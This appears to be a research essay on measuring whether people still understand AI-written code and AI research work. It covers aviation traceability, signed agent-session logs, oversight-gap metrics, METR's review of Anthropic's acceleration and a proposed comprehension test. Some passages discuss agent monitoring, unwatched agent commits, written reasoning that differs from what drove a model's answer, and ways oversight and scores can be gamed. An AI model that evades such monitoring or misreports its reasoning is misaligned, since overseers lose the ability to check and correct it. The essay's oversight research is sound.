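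Much generated code is also trivial. Redwood Research argues that AI makes it easy to produce lots of low-value code, which raises the share without adding much useful output. Nobody needs to understand a throwaway script that draws one chart. Other generated code does work that people would never have got round to. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Those fixes raised Claude's share even if they didn't reduce the amount of code people wrote.

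Reviewing code can also build understanding. A developer who questions the payment module line by line may know it better than a colleague who typed a similar one in a hurry and forgot it. People who know more may even have a higher share of AI-written code. In Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions, Claude did more work per instruction when the person had greater expertise in the subject. If that holds at the shop, its payments specialist could have the highest share of AI-written code on the team and the best understanding of that code.

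A sudden rise from 20% to 80% is therefore a good reason to check whether people still understand the code, but it doesn't predict the result.

### Figures that would make it informative

The share of code written by AI would be more useful if companies also published the total amount of code and the unit used to measure it, so readers could work out how much people still write. Companies should also leave out throwaway scripts, or report them separately, so that the code for a thousand charts doesn't hide a change to the payment system.

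The most useful addition would be the share of changes that a person had read and could explain. The approval rate doesn't measure this, because Google's engineers approved all of the AI-generated code in its 75% and the rate would be 100% whether they studied each change or only glanced at it. A company could pick 100 merged changes at random each quarter and ask the person responsible for each one what it does, why it is built that way and what else it could affect. A colleague would check the answers against the code. If the answers were correct for 60 changes, the true share would probably be between 50% and 70%. If each change took the two people half an hour in total, this would take 50 person-hours a quarter.

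Anthropic already publishes how many records of agents' work people review. Its monitoring software flags about 100,000 records each week for further checks and passes the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers, according to IT之家. The checks are meant to catch dangerous actions, so they don't show whether anyone understands the code the agents wrote.

Better records would make the sampling easier. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose attaching a signed record to each commit that agents helped write. The record would have to name the person accountable for the commit and could list the agents' sessions and any human reviewers. They note that the signature would make later tampering detectable but wouldn't show that the record was complete or true. The shop could use such a record to find out who reviewed the payment module, but somebody would still have to ask the reviewer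 how the module works.

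## What does traceability in safety certification prove about understanding?

Aviation regulators already require records that account for critical software piece by piece. The most important of these provide traceability, which means recorded links in both directions between each requirement and the design, code and tests that satisfy it. According to *Understanding the Challenges of Deploying Live-Traceability Solutions* (2023), engineers can use these links to see what a change might affect, check that nothing is missing and find out why a part exists. Someone who understands a system can do the same things, but a complete set of links does not by itself prove that anyone understands the system.

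The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to show that software meets the rules. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) says a company that chooses this way must follow the standard in all applicable respects. The standard consists of objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that a company has met them.

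### One requirement from start to finish

Suppose an aircraft has to warn its crew when it flies low with the landing gear up. The software team might write a high-level requirement to turn on the warning within one second if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the gear isn't locked down. A designer breaks this into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. One of these is to turn on the warning only after three consecutive readings show both conditions. A programmer then writes the line of code that checks each reading.

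The team gives each item an identifier and records the links. A reviewer who starts from a high-level requirement can find its code and tests, which lets her check that nobody forgot the requirement. If she starts from a line of code, she can find out why it is there. The team needs to store each link in only one direction, because a tool can work out the other. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) calls the belief that both directions must be stored a common misunderstanding.

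The high-level requirement doesn't mention three readings. The designer added them so that one faulty reading wouldn't set off the alarm. Engineers call this a derived requirement, and under DO-178C the team has to give a reason for it and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft. They might object that three readings take too long in a fast descent. The payment module's one-day wait is the same kind of decision. If the shop had followed DO-178C, it would have had to write down a reason for the wait.

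The team writes tests from the requirements, then measures structural coverage, how much of the code those tests ran. Here are three tests of the line that checks a reading.

| Test | Below 500 feet? | Gear not locked? | Counts towards a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |

Test 1 alone can run every statement, which gives statement coverage. Adding test 2 makes the check come out both ways, which gives decision coverage. With test 3, the tests together show that each condition can change the result by itself, which gives modified condition/decision coverage, the strictest measure.

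If some code never runs during the tests, the team has to find out why. There may be a missing test, or a requirement that nobody wrote down. If no requirement justifies the code, the team removes it. Code meant for another version of the aircraft can stay if the team shows that it can't run by accident.

### Levels and independence

How much of this a company must do depends on the harm a failure could cause. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains that a safety assessment of the system sets the level before the software standard applies.

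| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

Independence means that someone other than the developer does the checking, though a tool can sometimes do it instead. The standard is older than coding agents, so it doesn't specify whether an engineer who asked an agent for code counts as an independent checker of that code. At level D, the team doesn't have to trace requirements to the code.

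The standards for cars and medical devices are similar. ISO 26262, for cars, also requires links between safety requirements, design and tests, and recommends stricter coverage measures as the risk rises. Its strictest level is D, whereas aviation's is A. IEC 62304, for medical devices, has three classes, with C for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. It requires links between requirements, tests and the controls for each risk, but doesn't specify a coverage measure.

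### How good the links are in practice

Many projects have incomplete and inaccurate links because creating and maintaining them takes so much effort. *Traceability in the Wild* (2018) examined six open-source projects and found that developers had linked only about 60% of their changes to a feature request or bug report. Those teams had no regulator to satisfy, but *Mind the gap* (Rempel et al., 2014) compared seven safety-critical systems with the guidelines that applied to them and found that none fully conformed.

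Project records can be unusable if the links between them are missing. In *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), researchers tried to compare records from different phases of a company's projects but couldn't because the records weren't linked. They came to question whether full traceability is worthwhile in large projects, and advise companies to be selective, prioritizing links between requirements and tests. That advice is sensible for the online shop, but an aircraft maker can't drop the links its regulator requires.

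These studies don't give the cost of a link, but finding and checking links is clearly a lot of work. A project with 500 requirements and 2,000 functions has a million possible pairs. Software can suggest the likely ones. The classifier in *Traceability in the Wild* found 96% of the missing links, but only a third of its suggestions were right, so somebody would have to check about 290 suggestions to recover 96 links. In an experiment in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), updating links as the system changed took less effort and was more accurate than generating them again from scratch. That favours companies that have kept their links up to date, which is harder to do when an agent rewrites hundreds of functions a week.

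### What a complete trace shows

If the links are complete and correct, every part of the software has a stated reason, a test has checked each requirement, and somebody has signed for the result. Most of the code discussed so far would not meet this standard.

The trace doesn't show that anyone today can explain or change the system. A signature is evidence about one person on one day, and she may have left since. She may also have confirmed that a link existed without working out whether the reason for it was sound. Nobody can link code to a requirement they don't know about. The original makers of Fogbank didn't know that their material depended on an impurity, so even a perfect trace of their recipe would have left it out.

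With a trace, an engineer can locate a change with little further work, and the recorded reasons help them explain the design. But neither is evidence that the engineer could predict what the gear warning does when the height sensor fails, or repair the warning. Regulators require airline pilots to fly by hand in a simulator, but DO-178C contains no such test for the engineers who maintain the software. Auditors question engineers about samples of their work, which comes closer, but they do so to judge the project's evidence.

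A trace could be a good answer key, though. The shop could pick a requirement at random, hide its links, and ask an engineer which code implements it and what else would be affected if it changed. Preparing such questions is usually slow, but here the answers would already exist.

### Links and reasons that AI writes afterwards

An AI model can now read finished code and write the requirements, links and reasons that should have come first. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allows companies to fill gaps in the records afterward, through reverse engineering, when a component has to meet a higher level than before. An engineer who reconstructs the records by hand has to study the component, and probably understands it better by the end. If a model reconstructs them, the company gets the same documents, but the engineer may learn nothing.

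Traceability links are easier to check than the reasons behind design choices. An engineer can run a test to see whether the code meets a requirement. If she asks a model why the payment module waits a day, she might get the answer that banks often reset spending limits overnight. That could be a good reason to keep the wait, and for safety, having one may matter more than knowing why the agent chose it. But the answer isn't evidence that anyone considered spending limits when the agent chose a one-day wait, and a later reader couldn't tell from the record whether the reason was original or supplied afterward.

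The checks also have to be independent of the code. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if people or other tools fully and independently verify its output. A company that relies on the output without such checks should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. By that reasoning, an agent could write flight software today. But if one model writes the requirements, code, tests and trace links, the same misunderstanding can appear in all four, and the trace will still look consistent.

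### Why a trained model breaks the chain

Traceability assumes that somebody can point to the part of the software that meets a requirement. Nobody can do this with the shop's fraud model. The engineer can't link the requirement "hold orders that use a stolen card" to any one of the network's weights (the numbers set during training), and she can't trace a weight back to the reason for its value.

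In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out that test coverage fails for neural networks too. In ordinary code, a test runs some branches and skips others, so code that no test has run can reveal a missing test or requirement. In a neural network, every input runs every neuron, so one test can give 100% coverage. The shop could run the fraud model on a single order, report full coverage, and still know almost nothing about how the model will handle the next order.

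EASA extends the usual evidence with what it calls learning assurance. The company has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on data it wasn't trained on. Since nobody can trace a requirement to a model weight, much of the tracing concerns data instead.

To certify a model that finds the runway in a camera image, a company first describes the conditions in which the whole system will operate. It then sets narrower limits for the model, perhaps including brightness, weather and camera blur, and traces them to the system's operating conditions. It writes requirements for the data, including where each image came from and how it was processed, and divides the data into sets for training, validation and the final test. After training, it must show that the version installed on the aircraft behaves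 like the one it trained. The resulting record links requirements to data, data to a particular version of the model, and that version to test results. An investigator could use this record to discover that the training data contained few foggy mornings, but not to discover how the model recognises a runway.

EASA acknowledges that the process may not make a model's inner design transparent enough, especially for neural networks, so it adds objectives for explanations. The company has to list who needs these explanations during development or after an incident, such as engineers and safety investigators, and what expertise it expects them to have. Providing explanations doesn't guarantee that these people understand the model, but a forward simulation test could help determine whether they do.

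One objective in the guidance does concern people's abilities. The company has to assess whether users of the system might lose skills, train them to prevent it, and evaluate their skills at the end of the training. This is the closest the guidance comes to a comprehension test, but it applies to users such as pilots and controllers, and there is no equivalent for the engineers who build the models.

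Much of EASA's guidance on machine learning remains unsettled. EASA initially ruled out machine-learning components at levels A and B. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the guidance offers little direction on how to derive the model's limits and design from assumptions about the whole system, or how to keep them linked. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new version that adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. It has separately proposed detailed rules in response to the EU's AI Act.

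The FAA has started from individual projects. The FAA and Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, agreed on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes. The network performed a level D function, and the pilot could ignore its suggestions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about a planned joint standard because it focuses on the development process. The FAA wants more evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. Asking for this evidence seems right for testing reliability, since a careful process can still produce a bad model. But the evidence would do no more than EASA's approach to show that an engineer understands the model.

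### Adding the agent's work to the trace

A team can still link each line of AI-written code to a requirement, but it usually has no record of how the agent got from the requirement to the code. Kainan and Hershman propose keeping a signed record of this process for each commit. They call it agentic process evidence, and it could extend the trace to the agent's sessions.

In one example, a developer asks an agent to limit how often an ordering system accepts requests, and three sessions lead to one commit. Each session's log stores the prompts, the model's written reasoning, every tool call and the replies. After the commit, software outside the agent's control signs a statement that points to all three logs and includes a digital fingerprint of each. The statement also lists the models and tools, and can name the original request and the company guidelines the agent received. Before release,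 another program checks the statement and blocks the commit if the evidence is missing or doesn't match.

In a second example, an agent picks up a task and commits the code with nobody watching, and the statement names a responsible person who may never have looked at the code. A company could set a rule that blocks such commits. The link to a requirement is optional, so a company that wanted a trace in the aviation sense would have to make the link mandatory.

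The shop might learn from the logs where the payment module's one-day wait came from. The agent may have compared several intervals or copied the number from an example. Even an explicit reason would need checking, because the reasoning a model writes down isn't always what determined its answer. If the wait doesn't appear in the logs, the shop would know to decide the matter afresh instead of looking for a reason that may never have existed.

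Kainan and Hershman describe a design but don't report using it, and their employer, JFrog, sells the kind of storage it needs. To save human attention, they would have an AI model compare the logs with the company's written policies and call in a person only when needed. This could catch an agent that ignored its instructions, but fewer people would read what the agents did. The shop would get more from the logs if it had an engineer explain the module first, then checked her explanation against them.

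## Could comprehension measures guide AI developers and regulators?

Poorly understood software could do more harm at a company that builds AI models than at an online shop, where a payment module might charge some customers twice. Agents now do part of the research behind the AI company's next model, and a fault that nobody notices in one model can affect later ones. To be useful to the company's managers or a regulator, a comprehension measure would have to work as an indicator that they can track over time and use to decide when to act.

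### The oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over the work of developing AI, and with what effects. One of their concerns is whether people can still oversee that work, which they define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing an agent's output for errors. By this definition, someone overseeing a training run must be able both to tell when it has gone wrong and to stop it.

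The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight that the work needs and the oversight that people achieve:

gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved.

Chan and colleagues also distinguish what people achieve from their capacity, meaning what they could achieve with their expertise, time and tools. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes a month, and 300 of these need a reviewer who understands the code. The staff could review 200 properly, but tight deadlines mean they review only 150. That leaves a gap of 150 changes, including 50 that the staff could have reviewed. If the agents' output doubles and the staff review no more, 600 changes need review and the gap grows to 450. Real oversight is harder to count because some changes may matter far more than others.

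Automation could narrow the gap or widen it. Agents could free researchers to spend more time on review, and they leave detailed logs that people or other AI systems can check. But companies might employ fewer researchers, and those who remain could lose their detailed knowledge of the code because they no longer work on it directly. The results might also become harder to understand, for example if they rely on new mathematics.

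### What the metrics would record

Of the 14 metrics, three concern AI systems that misbehave, five mainly track what AI can do and how companies spend money and computing power, and six come closer to measuring human understanding.

| Metric | What the company would record | How it could mislead someone judging understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Hours spent writing code, designing experiments or reviewing AI output | An hour of review doesn't show what the reviewer grasped |
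| Defects by level of review | Share of AI outputs with faults, how severe they were and when people found them | Defects can fall because agents improve, or because nobody notices them |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | The same people can stay and know less |
| Staff views | Self-reported use of AI and gains from it | People misjudge their own speed and knowledge |
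| AI in major decisions | Whether AI proposed, analysed or recommended what people decided | Staff may understate AI's part |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take without approval | Approval can be a formality |

None of these measures tests whether researchers can predict, explain or repair what they are responsible for. Chan and colleagues classify only two of the 11, headcount and staff views, as informative about oversight capacity, which includes understanding. The staff survey would ask how helpful AI is for oversight tasks, and a researcher could answer "very" because she relies on AI instead of understanding the work herself.

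Another metric would compare AI working alone with a team of people and AI on the same tasks. If the people mostly supervise the AI and the team does better, that is good evidence that human oversight still improves results on those tasks. It wouldn't show whether a company's engineers understand the systems they run.

A comprehension score would fill this gap and make some of the other metrics easier to interpret. For example, if defect counts fall while comprehension scores hold steady, the agents have probably improved, but if both fall, reviewers may be missing faults.

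### What companies and METR track now

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the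 acceleration.

These figures measure the speed of progress, which could double with or without a loss of understanding. Researchers might be getting better at seeing why an experiment failed, or agents might be trying so many ideas that nobody needs to know why one works. The published evidence doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and outsiders can't tell whether any of it concerned understanding.

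Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the acceleration threshold in its safety policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

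In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that as it uses Claude to speed up its work, it may lose sight of some processes in a way that makes them "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control". To address this, the policy calls for recording critical development work and having AI search for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or AI systems. This could improve control, but Zinner describes no measure in the plan that would show whether staff understood less than they had a year earlier.

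OpenAI also publishes measures of its research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It added that people still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to deploy systems. People can't judge results well without understanding them, so this implies that they understand the results, which somebody could test. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), has sections on agent use, researchers' time, their views on AI, lines of code changed, experiments and a capability index, but none of its headings mentions comprehension.

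eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human workday. Several agents can run at once, so the figure doesn't mean that one agent did three days' research in a day. It also doesn't measure how much of the resulting work anyone understood.

### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act nearly makes understanding AI systems a legal duty. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can "properly understand" their relevant capacities and limitations, monitor them, interpret their output and stop them. An organisation that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the online shop used AI to rank job applicants, its hiring manager would need to know, for instance,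 if the system was unreliable for applicants with career gaps. The Act doesn't set a test or score to show that an overseer understands the system.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, they will apply to people who oversee a finished system in use, not to engineers who own code that an agent wrote. The payment module wouldn't count as a high-risk AI system. The fraud model probably wouldn't either, because the Act's category for credit checks excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

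California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large AI developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A company could include comprehension tests in its description, but the law doesn't require it to run any.

Members of the US Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluations test models, so a company could pass them without finding out what its engineers understand. But an evaluator who worked inside the company and could read its code would be well placed to test the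 engineers' understanding.

Some companies may accept such evaluators without a law requiring it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as a sign that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators voluntarily, but will adopt other measures to pace development only if the whole industry does.

### A usable indicator

Suppose an AI developer has 60 critical components, such as the code that scores a model's answers during training, the filter that removes dangerous data and the software that monitors agents. Each quarter, an outside evaluator picks ten of them at random. For each component, the evaluator also randomly picks five of the people who maintain it or would have to repair it. Each person answers 12 questions about it, under supervision and without AI.

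The evaluator writes the questions from the version of the code in use that week, and runs the code where possible to settle the answers. For the component that scores answers, the questions might be:

- If the checking program crashes, does the model get a score of zero or no score at all?
- Where would you make a change so that unfinished answers no longer count?
- What else would that change affect?
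- Why does the component ignore very long answers?

If an agent chose the length limit and nobody recorded a reason, "we don't know" should count as a correct answer. Otherwise people would score higher by inventing a reason.

Outside graders mark the answers, and the company gets a separate result for each component. To see how precise these results are, treat every answer as a separate draw with the same chance *p* of being right. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

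SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

where *n* is the number of answers. It is largest when *p* is 0.5. For one person with 12 questions, it is √(0.25 ÷ 12) = 0.144, or about 14 percentage points.

| Score for | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 12 | 14 points |
| One component, with five people | 60 | 6 points |
| All ten components, with 50 people | 600 | 2 points |

A single score is too imprecise for judging an individual. Someone who would get half of all possible questions right has a 7% chance of getting at least nine of 12 right, while someone who would get 80% right has a 21% chance of getting fewer than nine.

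The formula understates the error in the average over 50 people because it ignores differences between people and between questions. If people's true scores typically differ from the average by 20 points, the error rises from 2 points to about 3.4. If everyone also answers the same 12 questions, and the questions vary as much in difficulty, the error rises to nearly 7, because one unusually hard question lowers everybody's score. The evaluator should therefore write perhaps 30 questions for each component and give each person a different selection.

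The results for each component matter more than the average, which, as with teams A and B, can be high even when nobody understands one of the parts. If nine components score 80% and the monitoring software scores 20%, the average is still 74%. With 60 answers per component, the difference between 20% and 80% is far too large to be due to chance, but a component's score would have to fall by about 18 points between two quarters to be clearly distinguishable from noise.

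A random draw of ten components can also miss the ones that nobody understands. If nobody understands six of the 60, the draw has a 68% chance of including at least one of them. With a new draw every quarter, the chance of missing all six for a year is about 1%.

Staff surveys are easier to run than comprehension tests but can provide weak evidence. Anthropic used a survey on model use in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) judged that the results revealed little about overall risk because of problems with the sample size, the detail and framing of the questions, and people's ability to give calibrated answers. A comprehension test avoids the last problem because graders can check the answers. It could still have the other problems if the company tested too few people or asked only about easy parts of the code.

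### Objections to the indicator

Engineers will prepare for any test that matters, and some of that preparation would be useful. If the developer studies how her component handles a crash because somebody might ask, she learns something she needs to know. Memorising last quarter's answers would be less useful, so the questions have to be new. The company could also raise its scores by leaving confusing components off the critical list or by making its best engineers formally responsible for everything. The evaluator should therefore review the list, draw the names and record who was absent. Staff might still neglect components that aren't on the list, so the evaluator should occasionally draw one of those too.

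People could also have an AI answer the questions. Supervision prevents this but makes the test somewhat less realistic. A company that wants to know how its engineers perform with an agent could run a second test in which they may use it. It should report that result separately, because a high score with AI may show only that the agent can answer questions about the component.

Individual results are hard to keep private because only a few people may know a component. If two engineers maintain the monitoring software and its comprehension score is 20%, their colleagues will know whose answers those were. The evaluator can withhold names, give managers only component scores, and combine very small groups before reporting to anyone outside the company. But managers have to know which component needs help, so they can sometimes guess whose answers they were. As with any team score, the company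 should not use the results to decide pay or dismissals.

Trade secrets are a serious obstacle because the evaluator must read the code to write good questions. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders access to confidential material while keeping the right to redact what they publish. Comprehension scores should be easier to publish than METR's evidence, because a score of 40% on one unnamed component reveals almost nothing about how to train a model. Readers would still have to trust that the questions were hard enough, though the evaluator could publish some old questions after the company replaces the code they cover.

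The test would take little of a large developer's staff time. Fifty people spend an hour each taking it. Writing 300 questions at ten minutes each takes another 50 hours, and marking 600 answers at three minutes each takes 30. The total is 130 hours a quarter, or about 0.6% of the working time of the 50 people tested. Ten minutes is optimistic for an outsider who first has to learn the component. At an hour per question, the total would be 380 hours, still less than 2%. An AI could draft the questions, provided a person checked them.

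Nobody knows what comprehension score is safe. Oversight raises a similar problem because people disagree about how much safety is worth a given cost or delay, so Chan and colleagues focus on changes in how much oversight the work needs. A company can likewise compare each component's comprehension score with its past scores and, as in a drill, with newcomers' results. If the owners of the monitoring software do no better than newcomers, something is wrong whatever the safe level is. For a few questions, such as how to stop a training run, the company could reasonably insist that everyone on call know the answer.

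The most damaging objection is that nobody has yet shown that low scores predict failures in systems like these. A company could start to investigate this by testing the owners of all 60 components and recording failures over the next year. Suppose 12 of the 30 lower-scoring components fail (40%) and six of the other 30 do (20%). The difference has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so it could easily be chance. Pooling data from four similar companies would cut the standard error to about 6 points. The analysis would also have to account for complexity, since complicated components may both confuse their owners and fail more often. Until someone does this, a low score is a good reason to look more closely at a component, but not proof that it is dangerous.

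### Internal use, confidential reporting and binding thresholds

How good the evidence needs to be depends on what follows from a low score.

| Use | Who sees the scores | What a low score leads to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | Managers and the component's owners | Training, more review or fewer changes by agents | Managers can ignore it when they are in a hurry |
| Confidential reporting | A regulator or outside evaluator | Questions and closer inspection | The public can't check the results |
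| Binding threshold | A regulator, and perhaps the public | The company has to stop or change something | Nobody knows where to set it |

A company can start using the scores internally now. If a low score is wrong and the company trains two people on a component they already understood, it loses a few days. Chan and colleagues point out that many of their own metrics are lagging indicators, which change only after automation has happened. Defects, for example, are found after an agent has made the mistake. A comprehension test can find a gap in understanding before anything breaks, but the warning is useful only if the gap makes failures more likely or harder to repair.

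Companies could report their scores confidentially to the government, which would have less reason to ignore them. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop such reporting for several of their metrics, possibly combined into industry-wide figures, because companies consider the data sensitive. Combined comprehension figures would support the research on failures but hide a single badly understood component. A regulator would therefore need each company's component scores, while the public could see the combined figures. Companies would also have to use the same rules for choosing components and writing questions, or one could score higher by asking easier questions.

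A binding threshold would give companies the strongest reason both to address poor understanding and to manipulate the scores. Suppose a regulator required every tested component to score at least 70%, and a company had ten components tested each quarter. Even if its engineers would average 80% on every component, the company would have about a 20% chance each quarter of scoring below 70% on at least one. The regulator could order a second test before acting, but it would still need a reason to choose 70% rather than 60% or 90%.

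Such a line is hard to apply even with far more data, as Anthropic's acceleration threshold shows. METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 that spans the threshold of 2. Anthropic's public August report put it at less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one set of figures in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models at the time were low.

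Because evidence can arrive late, Anthropic's policy lets the company act on its forecasts. Zinner points out that this allows earlier decisions, but outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind them. A rule about comprehension could have the same trade-off. A company that plans to let agents rewrite its monitoring software next month can expect its staff's knowledge to fall out of date, and could schedule training before their comprehension scores drop. But a regulator would find it hard to enforce a minimum level of comprehension when the only evidence of a shortfall is the company's own forecast.

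A regulator could instead require developers to run the test without requiring any particular score. An outside evaluator would draw the components, and developers would have to report the results in confidence and explain what they did about the lowest scores. This would produce the data needed to check whether scores predict failures. If they do, the regulator could later set minimum scores for the kinds of component where low scores had most often preceded serious failures.
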